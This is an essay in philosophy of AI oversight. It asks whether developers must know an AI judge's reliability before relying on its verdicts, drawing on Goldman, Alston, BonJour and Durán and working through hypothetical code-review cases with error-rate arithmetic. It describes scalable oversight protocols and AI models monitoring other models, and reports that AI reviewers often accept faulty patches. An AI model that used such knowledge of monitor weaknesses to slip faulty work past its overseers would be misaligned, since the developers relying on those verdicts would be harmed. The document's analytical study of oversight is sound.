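# Must a judge's reliability be known to justify relying on its verdicts in scalable oversight?

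## What an AI judge does and what it means to justify relying on it

An AI judge is an AI model, or a person helped by one, that evaluates the outputs of another AI system. Its judgment on a single case is a verdict, such as "this answer is correct" or "accept". Here, "developers" means the people or organisations that rely on verdicts to form a belief, train a model or decide whether to release it. They use judges because AI systems produce more work than people can read, including some that people cannot assess even after reading it.

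Relying on a judge raises an old question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Someone who believes the readings of an accurate but untested thermometer will usually be right. Philosophers have long disputed whether she is also justified or would first need grounds for trusting the thermometer, and they have the same dispute about eyesight, memory and the word of strangers. The dispute matters in practice for AI judges because developers often lack ground truth, meaning right answers obtained independently of the judge, on the questions where they most want to use it.

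### Why developers use judges, and where the verdicts go

The pressure is clearest in software. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 programmers in which the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. In their own experiment with AI review, 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30 in fees, under nine cents each, and the same number by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $1.23. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a "lights-off" factory where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

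Human checking can be slow and expensive, and sometimes people may not be able to do it at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. Expert lawyers could verify a contract of several thousand pages, but it would take them a very long time. A person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, may be unable to tell whether the move is good. Human checking can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues trained models in 2024 to criticise code, and these critics found errors in training data that human raters had passed as flawless. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

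When checking is merely expensive, the developer can pay for it on a few hundred cases and find out how often the judge errs, but she cannot find this out at any price when people cannot check the verdicts at all.

The simplest use of a verdict is to form a belief, as when a developer reads that a judge marked 80% of a model's answers correct and concludes that the model is good at the task. Verdicts also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, and as filters on training data. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists both uses alongside model comparison. Other judges monitor systems in operation. By late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic already had models monitoring the written reasoning of other models and looking for attempted misuse, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Verdicts can inform release decisions too. *When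 Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines the choice to ship a new version based on test scores, and points out that running more test tasks reduces the random error in the score but not the judge's systematic error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines nonetheless treat verdicts as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

### Scalable oversight

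Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts, Amodei and colleagues introduced the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, where the limit was people's time. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Shah and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" and aim for feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it.

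Three protocols dominate the literature. In debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge, each trying to expose flaws in the other's answer, so that the judge has only to assess the flaws. Decomposition splits a hard question into subtasks that people can judge and combines the results. Recursive reward modelling uses human feedback to train helper models on easier problems, then uses the helpers in supervising work on harder ones. (Weak-to-strong generalisation takes another route: it accepts flawed supervision and looks for ways to make a stronger model end up more accurate than the labels it learned from.)

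All three protocols still need a judge who gets something right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that they assume a person can judge every subtask clearly and correctly, although experts will still disagree on some subtasks in open-ended research. The protocols are also unproven at scale. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical, and *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Most judges in everyday use are simply models given instructions and a case to evaluate.

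### Reliability as two error rates

A judge is reliable if it tends to give true verdicts on a stated kind of question under stated conditions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability in terms of what a process usually yields across the kinds of cases in which people use it. Reliability in this sense is a disposition, so a run of correct verdicts is only evidence of it.

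A judge that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways, by accepting a bad output or by rejecting a good one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, write q₁ for the probability that the judge accepts an output that is in fact correct, and q₀ for the probability that it rejects one that is in fact incorrect. The two error rates are then 1 − q₁ (false rejection) and 1 − q₀ (false acceptance). If a share θ of a model's outputs is correct, the share that the judge will accept on average is

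q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 will accept 60% of the outputs of a model that is right half the time, so a developer who reads the acceptance rate as the model's accuracy will overestimate it. The two kinds of error cancel when the model is right 75% of the time, and for a better model the acceptance rate is lower than the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues show how to correct this bias using estimates of q₁ and q₀, but getting those estimates requires a set of cases that people have labelled correctly.

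A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. Shen and colleagues looked at patches (small changes to a program) that AI agents wrote for the web framework Django, and found that about one in six of those that passed a standard benchmark's tests fail a stricter set. A judge that accepted every patch that passed the benchmark's tests, without looking at it, would be right 83% of the time but would catch none of the faulty ones.

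Real judges lean in that direction, toward accepting wrong answers. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 Django patches at three effort settings, for 810 reviews in all. Every patch had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of the labels. Across all settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). Even at the best setting, they accepted 45% of the wrong patches. The 59% figure may be somewhat too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, also found that accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60–65% of the three best judges' errors.

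Both rates also depend on the kind of question, sometimes drastically. In the comparison of five AI code reviewers in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), every model found about 70% of the security bugs but only 13% to 25% of the logic bugs, and four of the five found no performance bugs. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers would raise 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about the instruction files that steer coding agents. The best of the three AI reviewers raised 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict (the same concern, in the same direction, with a quotation to back it), but no plausible loosening would make that a good result. A claim that a judge is reliable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of question.

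### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a judge is reliable is a fact about the judge and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Whether a developer is justified in a belief she bases on the judge's verdict is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether the judge's reliability settles it. Whether it is responsible for her to act on the verdict also depends on the consequences of error. The same verdict on the same patch might be a good enough reason to update a hobbyist's game but not a hospital's infusion pumps.

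Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, show how the first two questions can have different answers. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits will treat the label with caution, while a novice may conclude that there is no room for doubt. The computer does the same thing in both cases, but the engineer's way of forming beliefs from its labels may be reliable and the novice's unreliable. On the third question, *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* distinguishes the justification of a belief from the moral justification for deploying a model, and bases the latter on sound human processes around the machine's outputs.

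Justification also differs from truth. If a developer takes a hundred beliefs from a judge with 95% accuracy, about five will be false. If the other ninety-five are justified, it is hard to deny that the five are too, since she formed them all in the same way and on the same grounds. A belief can also be true but unjustified, since someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a patch works will be right about half the time. To count as knowledge, a belief must be true and, on most accounts, not merely by luck. Justification is the pressing question for a developer because she has to decide before she learns which verdicts were true, if she ever does.

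### One judge, three cases

Suppose a company's coding agents write patches too complex for its engineers to check. A judge accepts or rejects each patch, and the company adds the accepted ones to its product.

In Case A, the judge is right 95% of the time on these patches, but nobody has tested it. The company installed it because it was available.

In Case B the judge is equally accurate, and the company has tested it well, for example by planting faults in patches of the same difficulty and counting how many the judge missed.

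In Case C, the judge scored 95% in a careful test on easy patches. The company now uses the judge on hard patches, where it is right 60% of the time.

Suppose that 100 of every 600 patches are bad and that the judge errs equally often on good and bad ones. In Cases A and B it accepts 480 patches, of which 5 are bad. In Case C it accepts 340, of which 40 are bad, and rejects 200 good ones. Case C is plausible. Shen and colleagues' figures imply that about 61% of verdicts were correct across 810 reviews, though they had deliberately loaded the sample with deceptive patches. Yang and colleagues found that the best AI reviewer caught 71.9% of known bugs in public code, but that reviewers did worse on complex changes. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

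The judge behaves identically in Cases A and B, so the same patches go into the product with the same faults. The cases differ only in what the company knows. Cases B and C can look the same to a manager who sees "95%" on a report and does not ask which patches the test contained.

Four philosophical positions imply different answers about these cases. The first is a form of process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing defeats it.

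| Position | Case A: accurate, untested | Case B: accurate, well tested | Case C: tested on easy patches, used on hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable judge is enough | The belief is justified. | The belief is justified. | The belief is not justified, because the judge is unreliable on hard patches. |
| The developer must have reason to think the judge reliable | The belief is not justified. | The belief is justified. | The belief is justified only if she has good reason to think the score carries over to hard patches. |
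| A judge may be trusted until there is reason for doubt | The belief is justified while she has no reason to doubt the judge. | The belief is justified. | The belief is justified until she has a reason for doubt, such as noticing that the patches have become harder. |
| Acting on a verdict demands more than believing it | Even if the belief is justified, using the patch is not responsible where errors could do serious harm. | Using the patch is responsible if the tested error rate is low enough for what is at stake. | Using the patch is not responsible without evidence about hard patches. |

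## The view that a reliable judge is enough

On this view, a developer is justified in believing a judge's verdict if the judge is in fact reliable and she has no reason to think otherwise. Neither she nor anyone else needs to know that it is reliable. The view comes from a theory about human beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified.

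### Goldman's theory, clause by clause

Goldman wanted to explain justified belief without relying on the idea of justification. Saying that a belief is justified when the believer has good reasons leaves open what makes a reason good, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out. Goldman's conditions could therefore mention beliefs, truth, causes and frequencies, but not evidence or grounds.

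Goldman began with older proposals and found that they all ignored how a person came to hold a belief. Being unable to doubt something is not enough to justify believing it, since some people during the Watergate affair may have been too dazzled by the presidency to doubt Nixon. Even a belief that could not possibly be false may be unjustified, as when someone arrives at a complicated mathematical truth through muddled reasoning. Goldman argued that perception, memory and sound reasoning yield justified beliefs because they mostly lead to truth, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation yield unjustified ones because they often lead to error.

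Goldman's basic condition is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses it from far away. Goldman did not say exactly how reliable a process must be, but he did not require it to be perfect.

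Reasoning and memory need a separate clause because they start from beliefs, and even flawless reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman called such a process conditionally reliable if a large enough share of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A belief from a conditionally reliable process is justified if the input beliefs are justified. A developer's belief about a patch fits this clause. She sees on her screen that the judge accepted the patch, and she concludes that the patch works. In Case A, where the judge is accurate but untested, her eyesight justifies her belief that the judge accepted the patch, and her inference that the patch works is correct for 475 of every 480 accepted patches.

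Goldman noted in a footnote that a chain of reliable steps can be unreliable. Suppose a decomposition protocol splits a question into ten subtasks, the final answer depends on all of them, and the judge is right on each 95% of the time, independently of the others. The judge will be right on all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), yet the final belief would still count as justified under the two clauses. Goldman answered that he was describing an ordinary concept that people had formed without such cases in mind, and that a theorist with other aims could strengthen the clauses. Anyone applying the theory to long chains of AI verdicts would have to strengthen them.

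The last clause deals with defeaters. Goldman imagined a man, Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are not genuine. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories. He does not seem justified, even though the memories are genuine and his memory is reliable. Goldman therefore added that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief if she had used it as well. Jones fails this condition because he could have given proper weight to what his parents told him.

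Goldman counted recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies as "available" processes, but he did not think that a believer must always gather new evidence. So a company that could have tested its judge and never did is not unjustified for that reason alone. But a company whose engineers have read several complaints about faults the judge missed, and have put them out of their minds, is in Jones's position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have pointed out that the clause works badly when a defeater is itself defeated, as might happen if a colleague warned the engineers about a judge and later withdrew the warning.

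### Children, animals and forgotten evidence

Goldman considered a simpler way to deal with Jones, which was to require the believer to have a second, reliably formed belief that her first belief was reliably formed. He rejected it mainly because of children and animals. A toddler who sees a dog in the garden is surely justified in believing it is there, but she has no beliefs about where her beliefs come from. If justification required such beliefs, none of hers would be justified.

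He also doubted that the extra belief would help. If the reliability of the toddler's eyesight cannot justify her belief about the dog, it is hard to see why the reliability of another process should justify a belief about her eyesight, or how that justification would extend to her belief about the dog.

Many adults believe things that they learned from excellent evidence but can no longer say where they learned them. Goldman held that memory can preserve the justification after the evidence is forgotten, so someone may have a justified belief and be unable to defend it.

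These examples make a good case that justification does not always require knowing that one's source is reliable, but they are less convincing about companies. Unlike a toddler who trusts her eyes, a company can ask whether its judge is reliable, and it chose the judge in the first place. An opponent can therefore exempt the toddler from this requirement and still apply it to the company. Laurence BonJour's objection about a reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to trust his power relies on the same difference. The defender of the view needs a further reason to think that a reflective adult's belief can be justified when she does not know that its source is reliable.

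### Alston's charge of level confusion

In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), William Alston distinguished between being justified in believing something and being justified in believing that one is so justified. The second requires some grounds for thinking that one's source is good. He argued that philosophers go wrong when they apply this requirement to the first without noticing the difference.

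In one passage Alston criticised Keith Lehrer, who had argued that a person looking at something red needs independent information that the conditions are normal and that he is in a normal state. Alston agreed that the conditions must be normal, but asked why the person must also know that they are. Later in the paper he gave much the same answer to a sceptic who argues that a man looking out of his window does not know that a car is parked outside, because he cannot rule out that an all-powerful spirit is producing what he sees. Alston compared this to eating. Cardboard will not nourish anyone, but a dinner can nourish a person who has not ruled out that it is cardboard, because its effect on him depends on what it is made of.

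Alston thought that ordinary learning often works this way. His dog knew that a walk was coming because it saw him getting out its chain, though the dog had no concept of evidence. A man who unthinkingly assumes that his local newspaper is reliable can still learn the local news from it if the assumption is true. Alston also distinguished being justified from being able to show it. On his account, a belief needs only to satisfy a valid principle of justification. The believer does not also need a justified belief that it does, so there is no endless series of justifications to complete.

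In Case A, then, the company can be justified in believing that a patch works while it is not justified in believing that the judge is reliable. An auditor who asked for a defence of the patch would get no answer, and Alston would say that this exposes a gap only at the higher level. (The company could not close the gap by counting the judge's own verdicts in its favour, which would be bootstrapping.)

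But another passage in the same paper raises a problem for Case A. Bruce Aune had argued that clear-headed people never accept a claim merely because someone makes it. Alston replied that Aune was describing what it takes to accept another person's claim, and agreed with him on that point. He wrote that I am justified in accepting what you tell me only if I am justified in supposing that you are justified in believing it, because my access to the fact is through yours. Similarly, a developer who cannot assess a patch herself has access to it through the judge. If a verdict is like another person's claim, she needs some justification for trusting the judge, and the company in Case A seems to have none. The company installed the judge because it was available, which is not a reliable way to find accurate judges, so even a reliabilist should count the company's trust in it as unjustified.

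If the verdict is more like a thermometer reading, Alston's main argument applies and the company is justified in relying on it. His newspaper example suggests the same, but newspapers make claims too, and the example is hard to reconcile with what he conceded to Aune. Alston's distinction shows that one common argument for requiring knowledge of reliability is bad, but it does not settle whether relying on an AI judge is more like using one's eyes or taking someone's word.

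### From the believer's mind to the machine

Goldman's theory is also hard to apply to AI judges because he limited belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. Under that restriction, the judge isn't part of the process, so an engineer who reads "accept" and believes it uses the same mental process whether the judge is good or bad.

Goldman also discussed an example close to Case A, in which the Pope is infallible and someone believes whatever he asserts. The process is perfectly reliable, but Goldman granted that we would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. He tentatively suggested that the relevant processes should be able to take inputs with any content, which rules out "believe it if the Pope asserts it". This restriction seems to rule out "believe it if this judge accepts it" too. We would then have to assess a broader process,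 such as believing what software reports, whose reliability has little to do with this judge. Goldman's 1979 theory therefore does not clearly support the conclusion about Case A that people draw from it.

Later reliabilists removed the restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg argued in 2010 that the justification for a belief based on someone's word depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed her own belief. If the speaker's belief falls just short of being justified, the listener's does too, however well the listener handled what she heard. Philosophers of computing have extended this view to machines.

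### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) as an account of computer simulations. Adapting Goldman's formula, they argued that a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if a reliable process produced it. They were responding to the problem of opacity, which is that nobody can go through every step of a large computation the way a mathematician can go through a proof. Justification therefore has to come from something other than checking each step.

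Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. Durán means a propensity to produce them, which a good record does not guarantee. The definition then adds that, to achieve this, people must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm through "reliability indicators". He sorts these into three types:

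- Technical performance covers such things as error rates, validation against independent data, the handling of training data and the choice of architecture. For an AI judge, this would include its rates of false acceptance and false rejection.
- Computer-based scientific practice concerns whether the algorithm builds in sound knowledge of its subject. A judge of security patches would need a good account of what makes code insecure.
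- The social construction of reliability includes debate, replication, clinical trials and the other ways in which a community comes to accept or reject an algorithm's outputs.

Durán argues that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By his account, it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal, because nothing connects the network to what is known about crime. He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments,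 had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses.

The face classifier is hard to fit into the definition. If the network would continue to be right about 95% of new faces, then it produces true outputs most of the time, and people who believe it are justified under the definition. Durán might answer that it would not remain that accurate, and he does doubt that its accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. But then the missing indicators are evidence that the network is unreliable, and a theory on which reliability suffices should not require the believer to have evidence about reliability.

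Whether the company in Case A is justified depends on how one reads the indicators. If they are the practices by which engineers make an algorithm reliable, the maker of the company's judge presumably did something right, and the company is justified even though it doesn't know what that was. If someone must have validated the judge, whether or not the company knows of it, the company is not justified, because nobody has tested the judge. If the company itself must be able to point to the indicators, the theory becomes a version of the one it opposes.

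Alston's distinction best resolves this difficulty. The indicators can justify the higher-level belief that an algorithm is reliable, while its actual reliability justifies belief in its outputs. This also explains why Durán discusses indicators at such length, since a developer deciding whether to install a judge is asking whether it is reliable. But from the theory alone, she can conclude only that she should use a reliable judge.

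### When a reliable algorithm makes a terrible mistake

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys objects that counting true outputs ignores how bad the false ones are. Suppose a face-recognition system almost always identifies the right suspect and then misidentifies one innocent person. The error barely changes the frequency of correct outputs, but Humphreys thinks it can be grave enough to make us stop judging the system reliable.

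Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies with conditions for deciding when such an error should change our assessment. The first step is to check whether the error was bad luck. If independent runs under similar conditions produce the same serious error, the fault is probably systematic. This is easy to check with an AI judge, which can review the same patch again for a few cents, but repeat runs are not always possible elsewhere. The Ariane 5 rocket failed about 37 seconds into its flight because software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a number too large for the space allotted to it. The software had worked on the earlier rocket, as the judge in Case C had worked on easy patches.

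Durán traces systematic errors to indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator holds only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition system validated on uncovered faces may fail when everyone is wearing a mask, and users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. In Case C this would mean suspending trust in the judge when the hard patches arrive. An incorrect indicator, such as the face classifier's accuracy, never supported the claim of reliability. Here Durán adapts the idea of a defeater. Users may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available that would lead them to give up the belief.

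Durán illustrates the problem of missing indicators with NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. It flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody assessing the system had considered. Because it is hard to plan for unforeseen problems, Durán gives extra weight to scrutiny by the relevant community, which may override the other indicators. He describes this as a partial return to a human-centred epistemology.

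The reply refutes the claim that one grave error shows an algorithm to be unreliable. Any account that lets people rely on fallible sources has to tolerate some errors, and some of them will be serious. Humphreys' worry may also be partly about action, since the harm an error would do affects how one should use an output, and Schmidt and Blatt's revision of reliabilism gives responsibility a larger role. But Durán's safeguards are much weaker where oversight most needs them. Rerunning the judge helps only after someone has recognised an error, and community scrutiny requires people who can assess the outputs. If nobody can check the patches, the worst mistakes may never be found. The rule about changed conditions holds up best, because the company could still notice that its patches had become harder.

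### The generality problem

This view assumes that the process behind a belief has a definite reliability. But a single event, such as a judge reviewing a particular patch, happens only once and so has no error rate. Only types of process have error rates, and every event belongs to many types. Goldman noticed this difficulty in 1979, and Richard Feldman and Earl Conee later developed it into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as perhaps the most widely discussed problem for the theory. In their example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near his house. The process might be perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each of these may have a different degree of reliability. Unless something makes one of them the right type, the theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

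The problem is acute for AI judges because their accuracy varies so much. The same verdict can be described as coming from "this model", "this model with this prompt" or "this model on hard security patches". The five reviewers in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found about 70% of security bugs but at most a quarter of logic bugs, so a claim about the reliability of "AI code review" averages over very different detection rates.

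Even a single judge on a single stream of patches has no one figure. Take the judge in Case C, which is right 95% of the time on easy patches and 60% on hard ones. Suppose that the company gives it equal numbers of each, that one in six of the hard patches is bad, as before, and that the judge has just accepted a hard patch. The developer's belief that the patch is good belongs to all of these types:

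| Type of process | Share of resulting beliefs that are true |
|---|---|
| Believing any verdict of this judge | 77.5% |
| Believing any of its verdicts on hard patches | 60% |
| Believing it when it accepts a hard patch | 88% |
| Believing its verdict on this very patch | 100% or 0%, if it always gives the same verdict |

If justification requires 80%, the belief is justified under the third description and unjustified under the first two. When the judge rejects a hard patch, it is right only 23% of the time. Even the 88% is only five percentage points better than the 83% someone would get by believing every hard patch to be good without consulting a judge. Reliabilists are likely to say that the belief in Case C is unjustified, but this assumes that "its verdicts on hard patches" is the relevant type. The type in the last row is too narrow to be useful, because types that narrow would make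 every true belief justified and every false one unjustified.

Anyone assessing a judge's reliability also has to choose which period to assess. Matthew Frise points out that a process can be more reliable in one period than another. Weather forecasting, for example, is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. A judge may likewise get better or worse when its provider updates the model, and the assessor then has to decide whether its record before the update counts.

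James Beebe proposed in 2004 that the relevant type is the information-processing procedure, or algorithm, that produced the belief, narrowed to the broadest class of cases within which no further division would change how often the procedure is right. Lyons's 2019 version combines the procedure with the factors that affect it in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. This approach looks promising for AI judges, because engineers can specify the model, prompt and settings exactly, which nobody can do for Smith's brain. But the same model and prompt handle every patch, so the type still depends on how the cases are narrowed. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that Beebe's method either fails to select a unique type or narrows it until a procedure counts as reliable whenever the belief it produced is true. For example, if a judge always returns the same verdict on the same patch, any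 class containing both right and wrong verdicts can be divided in a way that changes the success rate, so the narrowing need not stop until each class is all right or all wrong. Lyons's version avoids this if its factors include only such things as the length of the code, but someone must first find out which factors matter for a given model.

Olsson suggested that common sense can settle which type a belief-forming process belongs to, because people naturally describe such processes at a middle level of detail, much as they say "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In the psychological research he cited, at least 530 of 540 responses agreed on the same middle-level word for an object. Martin Jönsson then showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed on the verb for how each character did it. Their estimates of reliability also correlated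 with their judgments about justification. For an AI judge, people would probably settle on "the AI checked it". That type may be far too broad to be useful, since it covers both reviewers that catch most bugs of a given kind and reviewers that catch none.

**Sharing the problem.** Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop replied that rival theories face the problem too. Those who think justification comes from evidence must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and Comesaña argued that this raises the same question about types. Bishop's point applies to Case B, where the company has tested its judge. An engineer there who reasons that this patch is probably good because the judge scored 95% must also decide which patches the 95% describes. A critic of reliabilism therefore cannot escape the problem by demanding tests, but neither reply identifies the right type.

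Goldman later answered that people routinely judge processes reliable without assigning them to a unique type or specifying them in detail. If Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots using much the same technique, a friend who watches her can conclude that her way of shooting is fairly reliable, even if he cannot describe it precisely. That conclusion is reasonable while she keeps shooting from similar spots, but her record is little evidence of her chances from the halfway line. Similarly, a judge that has been reliable on easy patches may not be reliable on much harder ones.

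None of these replies fixes a single type for an AI judge's verdict, but a developer can do better by starting from the decision she has to make. If she is deciding whether to merge every patch that this judge, with this prompt, accepts from this stream of work, the rate that matters is the share of those accepted patches that are good. That share has a definite value even if nobody knows it, so there is an answer to whether the policy is reliable. It is harder to say whether her belief about one particular patch is justified, because the patch may belong to a recognisable group, such as changes to the login system, on which the judge does much worse. It seems wrong for her to rely on the overall rate when she can see that the patch is in such a group. But if the relevant type depends on which differences she can recognise, then whether her belief is justified depends partly on what is accessible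 to her, and the judge's reliability is not enough by itself.

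## The view that the developer must have reason to think the judge reliable

Internalists go further and hold that a developer's justification depends entirely on what is accessible to her. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes BonJour's definition that a theory of justification is internalist if and only if it requires every factor needed for a person's belief to be justified to be cognitively accessible to that person. In Case A, the judge is accurate but untested, so nobody at the company has access to the fact that it is accurate. An internalist will therefore deny that its accuracy can justify anyone there in believing that a patch works.

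### Four strengths of the requirement

"Reason to think the judge reliable" could mean anything from knowledge that it is reliable to a report that the developer has never asked to see. The table starts with the strictest version.

| What the developer needs | Someone who has this, but not what the row above requires |
|---|---|
| She knows that the judge is reliable. | (Strictest version) |
| She justifiably believes that it is reliable. | A sound test happened, by bad luck, to flatter a poor judge, and she believed the result. |
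| She has evidence that it is reliable, whether or not she has drawn the conclusion. | The results of a good test are in front of her, but she has not yet thought about what they imply. |
| She could find such evidence. | A colleague has the results, and she has not asked for them. |

The third version requires propositional justification, which means having good grounds for a belief whether or not one holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Alice, who has evidence that housing prices will go up but has not processed it. Many internalists focus on this kind of justification because basing a belief on evidence may involve causes that the believer cannot access.

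The fourth version requires only possible access, by which philosophers usually mean access by reflection or introspection. If running an experiment also counted, the company in Case A would meet the requirement because it could plant faults in some patches and count how many the judge missed, but a company with no way to test its judge would not meet it. It is hard to see why a company that neglected an easy test should fare better than one that had no test to run.

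The two strictest versions resemble two general principles. KK is the principle that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and JJ is the principle that anyone who is justified in believing something is justified in believing that she is justified. If a verdict can give knowledge only when the judge is reliable, then by KK a developer who learns from a verdict that a patch works must be in a position to know that the judge is reliable. JJ has the same consequence for justification. But both principles are much broader than the requirement, because they apply to every belief, including beliefs about one's own knowledge and justification.

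Philosophers have disputed KK since Jaakko Hintikka introduced epistemic logic in 1962, and in 2000 Timothy Williamson made an influential case against it. To apply his argument to a judge, suppose that a developer can measure accuracy only to within two percentage points. She can know that her judge is right at least 90% of the time only if the true figure is at least 92%. To know that she knows this, she would have to know that the figure is at least 92%, which requires it to be at least 94%. If it is 93%, she knows that the judge is right at least 90% of the time but does not know that she knows. She has still met the strictest requirement in the table, so one can require knowledge of a judge's reliability and reject KK.

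### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980, BonJour described Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power, or his having it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought it plain that Norman's belief is not justified, although a reliable process produced it. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, quotes BonJour's later comment on a similar clairvoyant, Amanda, that as far as she can tell, her belief has the same status as a stray hunch. The company in Case A is in much the same position, since it could not tell its judge from one that accepts patches at random.

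Keith Lehrer's 1990 example is closer to an AI judge because it involves a device. A surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, along with a computer that gives him thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp doesn't know about the device, and though he is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, he accepts the thoughts without ever checking them. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this. Unlike Truetemp, the engineers in Case A know that they have a device and which opinions come from it. If anything, this makes their position worse, because they can ask whether the device works.

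Some externalists answer with examples that support the opposite conclusion. In one by Amia Srinivasan, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, though she cannot say what he did to suggest it. He is racist, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows this and is justified in believing it. The example is persuasive, but we naturally assume that Nour's sensitivity comes from long experience of people, whereas the company has no experience of whether its judge is right.

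In one of his two replies, from 1986, Goldman argued that Norman has a defeater. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that he had inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. He has noticed nothing of the kind, so he has reason to think he is not clairvoyant. *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010) quotes a similar reply to Lehrer from Alvin Plantinga, who argued that Truetemp believes he is built like other people, knows that none of them can sense the temperature in this way, and sees them scoff when he claims that he can.

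This reply fits real companies better than it fits Norman, because BonJour could describe Norman as too new to his power to have noticed anything. Most engineers who install an AI reviewer have heard that such reviewers miss faults, as the ones Shen and colleagues tested often did. An engineer who knows this has some reason to doubt an untested judge. A reliabilist can therefore agree with an internalist that a well-informed company in Case A is not justified. They still disagree about a company that has heard nothing about AI reviewers.

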